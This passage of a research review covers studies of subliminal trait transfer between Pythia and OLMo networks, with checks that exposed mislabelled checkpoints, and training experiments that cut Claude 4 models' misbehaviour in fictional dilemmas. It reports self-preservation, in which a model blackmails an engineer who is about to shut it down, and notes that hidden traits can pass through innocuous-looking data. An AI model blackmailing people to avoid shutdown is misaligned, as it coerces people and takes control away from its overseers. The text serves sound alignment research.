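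In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) changed these properties one or two at a time. They used Pythia networks of 160 million weights and OLMo networks of about a billion, all without post-training. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. The student trained on 10,000 of these continuations. A control student trained on numbers that the same network had generated before it acquired the preference.

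The team counted a student as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of networks did. The table shows how often students succeeded and by how much the successful students' probabilities exceeded those of their matching controls.

| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
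| The whole pretraining run | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| The whole pretraining run | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights, not data | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students succeeded than would by chance. Tang and colleagues estimated the chance level by repeatedly shuffling which students counted as controls. Of the 26,879 Pythia students that shared neither property with their teachers, 5,010 succeeded, while 95% of the shuffles gave 586 successes or fewer. Preferences also passed between Pythia networks of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, which can't share initial weights. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require shared initial weights.

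Shared initial weights can still make transfer stronger. In Pythia, students that shared only initial weights with their teachers rose much further than students that shared only data order or neither. The low median of 0.8 is partly due to pooling, because that row contains a larger proportion of animals that transferred weakly. For dogs alone, the four Pythia medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6, so shared initial weights still show an advantage, but shared data order shows no benefit.

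OLMo networks showed no advantage from sharing initial weights alone. This experiment is not exactly comparable to the Pythia one, in which networks with the same initial weights trained on the same text in a different order. The OLMo networks trained on different collections of text, and this may have erased more of what they had in common at the start.

The thousands of students came from far fewer pretrained networks. For example, the Pythia pairs that shared neither property were the 12 possible pairings of four networks. Tang and colleagues compared conditions by shuffling whole pairs rather than individual students, which avoids treating every student as independent. But pairs that have a network in common are not fully independent either.

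Earlier attempts may have failed partly because networks differ in how well they pass on a trait and how well they pick one up. Tang and colleagues found that these abilities develop separately during pretraining. At step 85,000, one Pythia network was a better teacher than student. Its numbers affected later checkpoints more than they affected the network itself. A transfer may therefore fail because the teacher is weak or the student is unresponsive, so a few failures can't show that all unrelated pairs will fail.

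The training method matters too. In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. With this method, the preference passed between Pythia networks in all four conditions, and students from the teacher's own pretraining run had no consistent advantage.

### Reruns with the wrong labels

Tang and colleagues found that some of the networks they had planned to use were not what their labels said. The PolyPythias collection includes three networks that supposedly have the same data order as the original Pythia but different initial weights. In fact, all three had trained from Pythia's initial weights. The team established this from the saved checkpoints:

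1. Each network has 50 blocks of weights that start out random. At step 0, these blocks differed from Pythia's by about √2 times their own size. Independent draws should give that distance, because two long random lists of numbers are almost perpendicular and the diagonal of a square is √2 times its side.
2. At step 1, the same blocks matched Pythia's exactly. Training couldn't have done this, since the first step had a step size of zero. Something had replaced the weights.
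3. Some rows in the table of token weights are padding and correspond to no token in the data. Training only shrinks them, so they keep their original direction. In the finished networks, these rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1 (cosine above 0.999999997). The networks therefore really had grown from the replacement weights.

The team pretrained two networks with initial weights that really were different. If it had trusted the labels, it would have counted transfer between networks with the same initial weights as evidence that transfer doesn't require shared initial weights.

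The mislabelled networks ended training about as far from Pythia as networks with a different data order did, even though they shared both initial weights and data order with Pythia. Traits also passed between them and Pythia less well than within Pythia itself. The networks apparently diverged because the optimiser's running average of past updates still included one calculated from the discarded weights.

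A similar check indicated that three networks had not received their training data in the documented order. A token's row in the table doesn't change noticeably until the token appears in training, so the set of unchanged rows at an early checkpoint can help identify the text used so far. The three full reruns that the team checked had new initial weights, as labelled.

Keeping the rest of the recipe fixed was also difficult. The team retrained the original Pythia twice from its own seed, but one rerun used a software version that lowered the step size more slowly than the original. They discovered this later, after noticing that the padding rows had shrunk too much. The other rerun used the original version, but a trait passed between it and the original Pythia only about as well as between networks with different data orders. Researchers who rely on reruns, including their own, need to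 check the early checkpoints before they attribute a difference to the one thing they meant to change.

### Changing what happens after pretraining

Companies can test changes to post-training far more cheaply than changes to pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested such changes at Anthropic to investigate why its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an engineer is about to shut the model down, and the model can blackmail him over an affair.

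The team considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or other training might have encouraged it indirectly. Or safety training might not have covered situations in which the model acts through software tools, leaving it to behave as AIs do in the stories it read during pretraining. To test these, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several data sets and measured how often it misbehaved across three kinds of dilemma:

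| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

The AI behaves well in both the second and third rows but explains itself differently. The team also tested leaving out a step from how it made the advice conversations. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than demonstrating the action alone. Rewriting may also have changed the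 length or style of the answers, so reasons may not account for the whole effect.

Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit. Training on the advice conversations gave the best result on that audit as well, although they were much less similar to the test.

Other experiments started from a pretrained model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The team trained some versions on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave every version some ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

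Stories about good AIs helped here, whereas Tice and colleagues found that fiction had little effect. The Claude stories often described a character's reasoning and were mixed with more direct documents, and the models trained on them were more capable. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

Kutasov and colleagues now think that the gap in safety training is largely responsible. The results support part of this explanation, because better safety data reduced the behaviour and further reinforcement learning did not bring it back. But they don't establish where the behaviour originally came from. Every version in a comparison shared the same pretraining, so the comparisons can't show what Claude would have done without stories about dangerous AIs. The fact that good stories reduce blackmail doesn't prove that bad stories caused it. Testing that would require pretraining a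 model without the bad stories, as Tice and colleagues did at a smaller scale with their filtered network.

Starting from a finished model such as Sonnet 4 leaves even more questions unanswered. Adding advice conversations at the end shows that they can correct the behaviour, but they might have had a different effect in the original post-training, before the model's behaviour was established. The main text also doesn't report how many seeds were used for these comparisons. The fall from 22% to 1% is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between 3% and 1% could be chance. Even with more post-training seeds, all the results would still depend on one or two pretraining runs.

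The effect of post-training can also depend on the model's earlier training data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Researchers who varied only the fine-tuning would have attributed those values to the fine-tuning examples, and might have reached a different conclusion if the models had first been trained on other documents.
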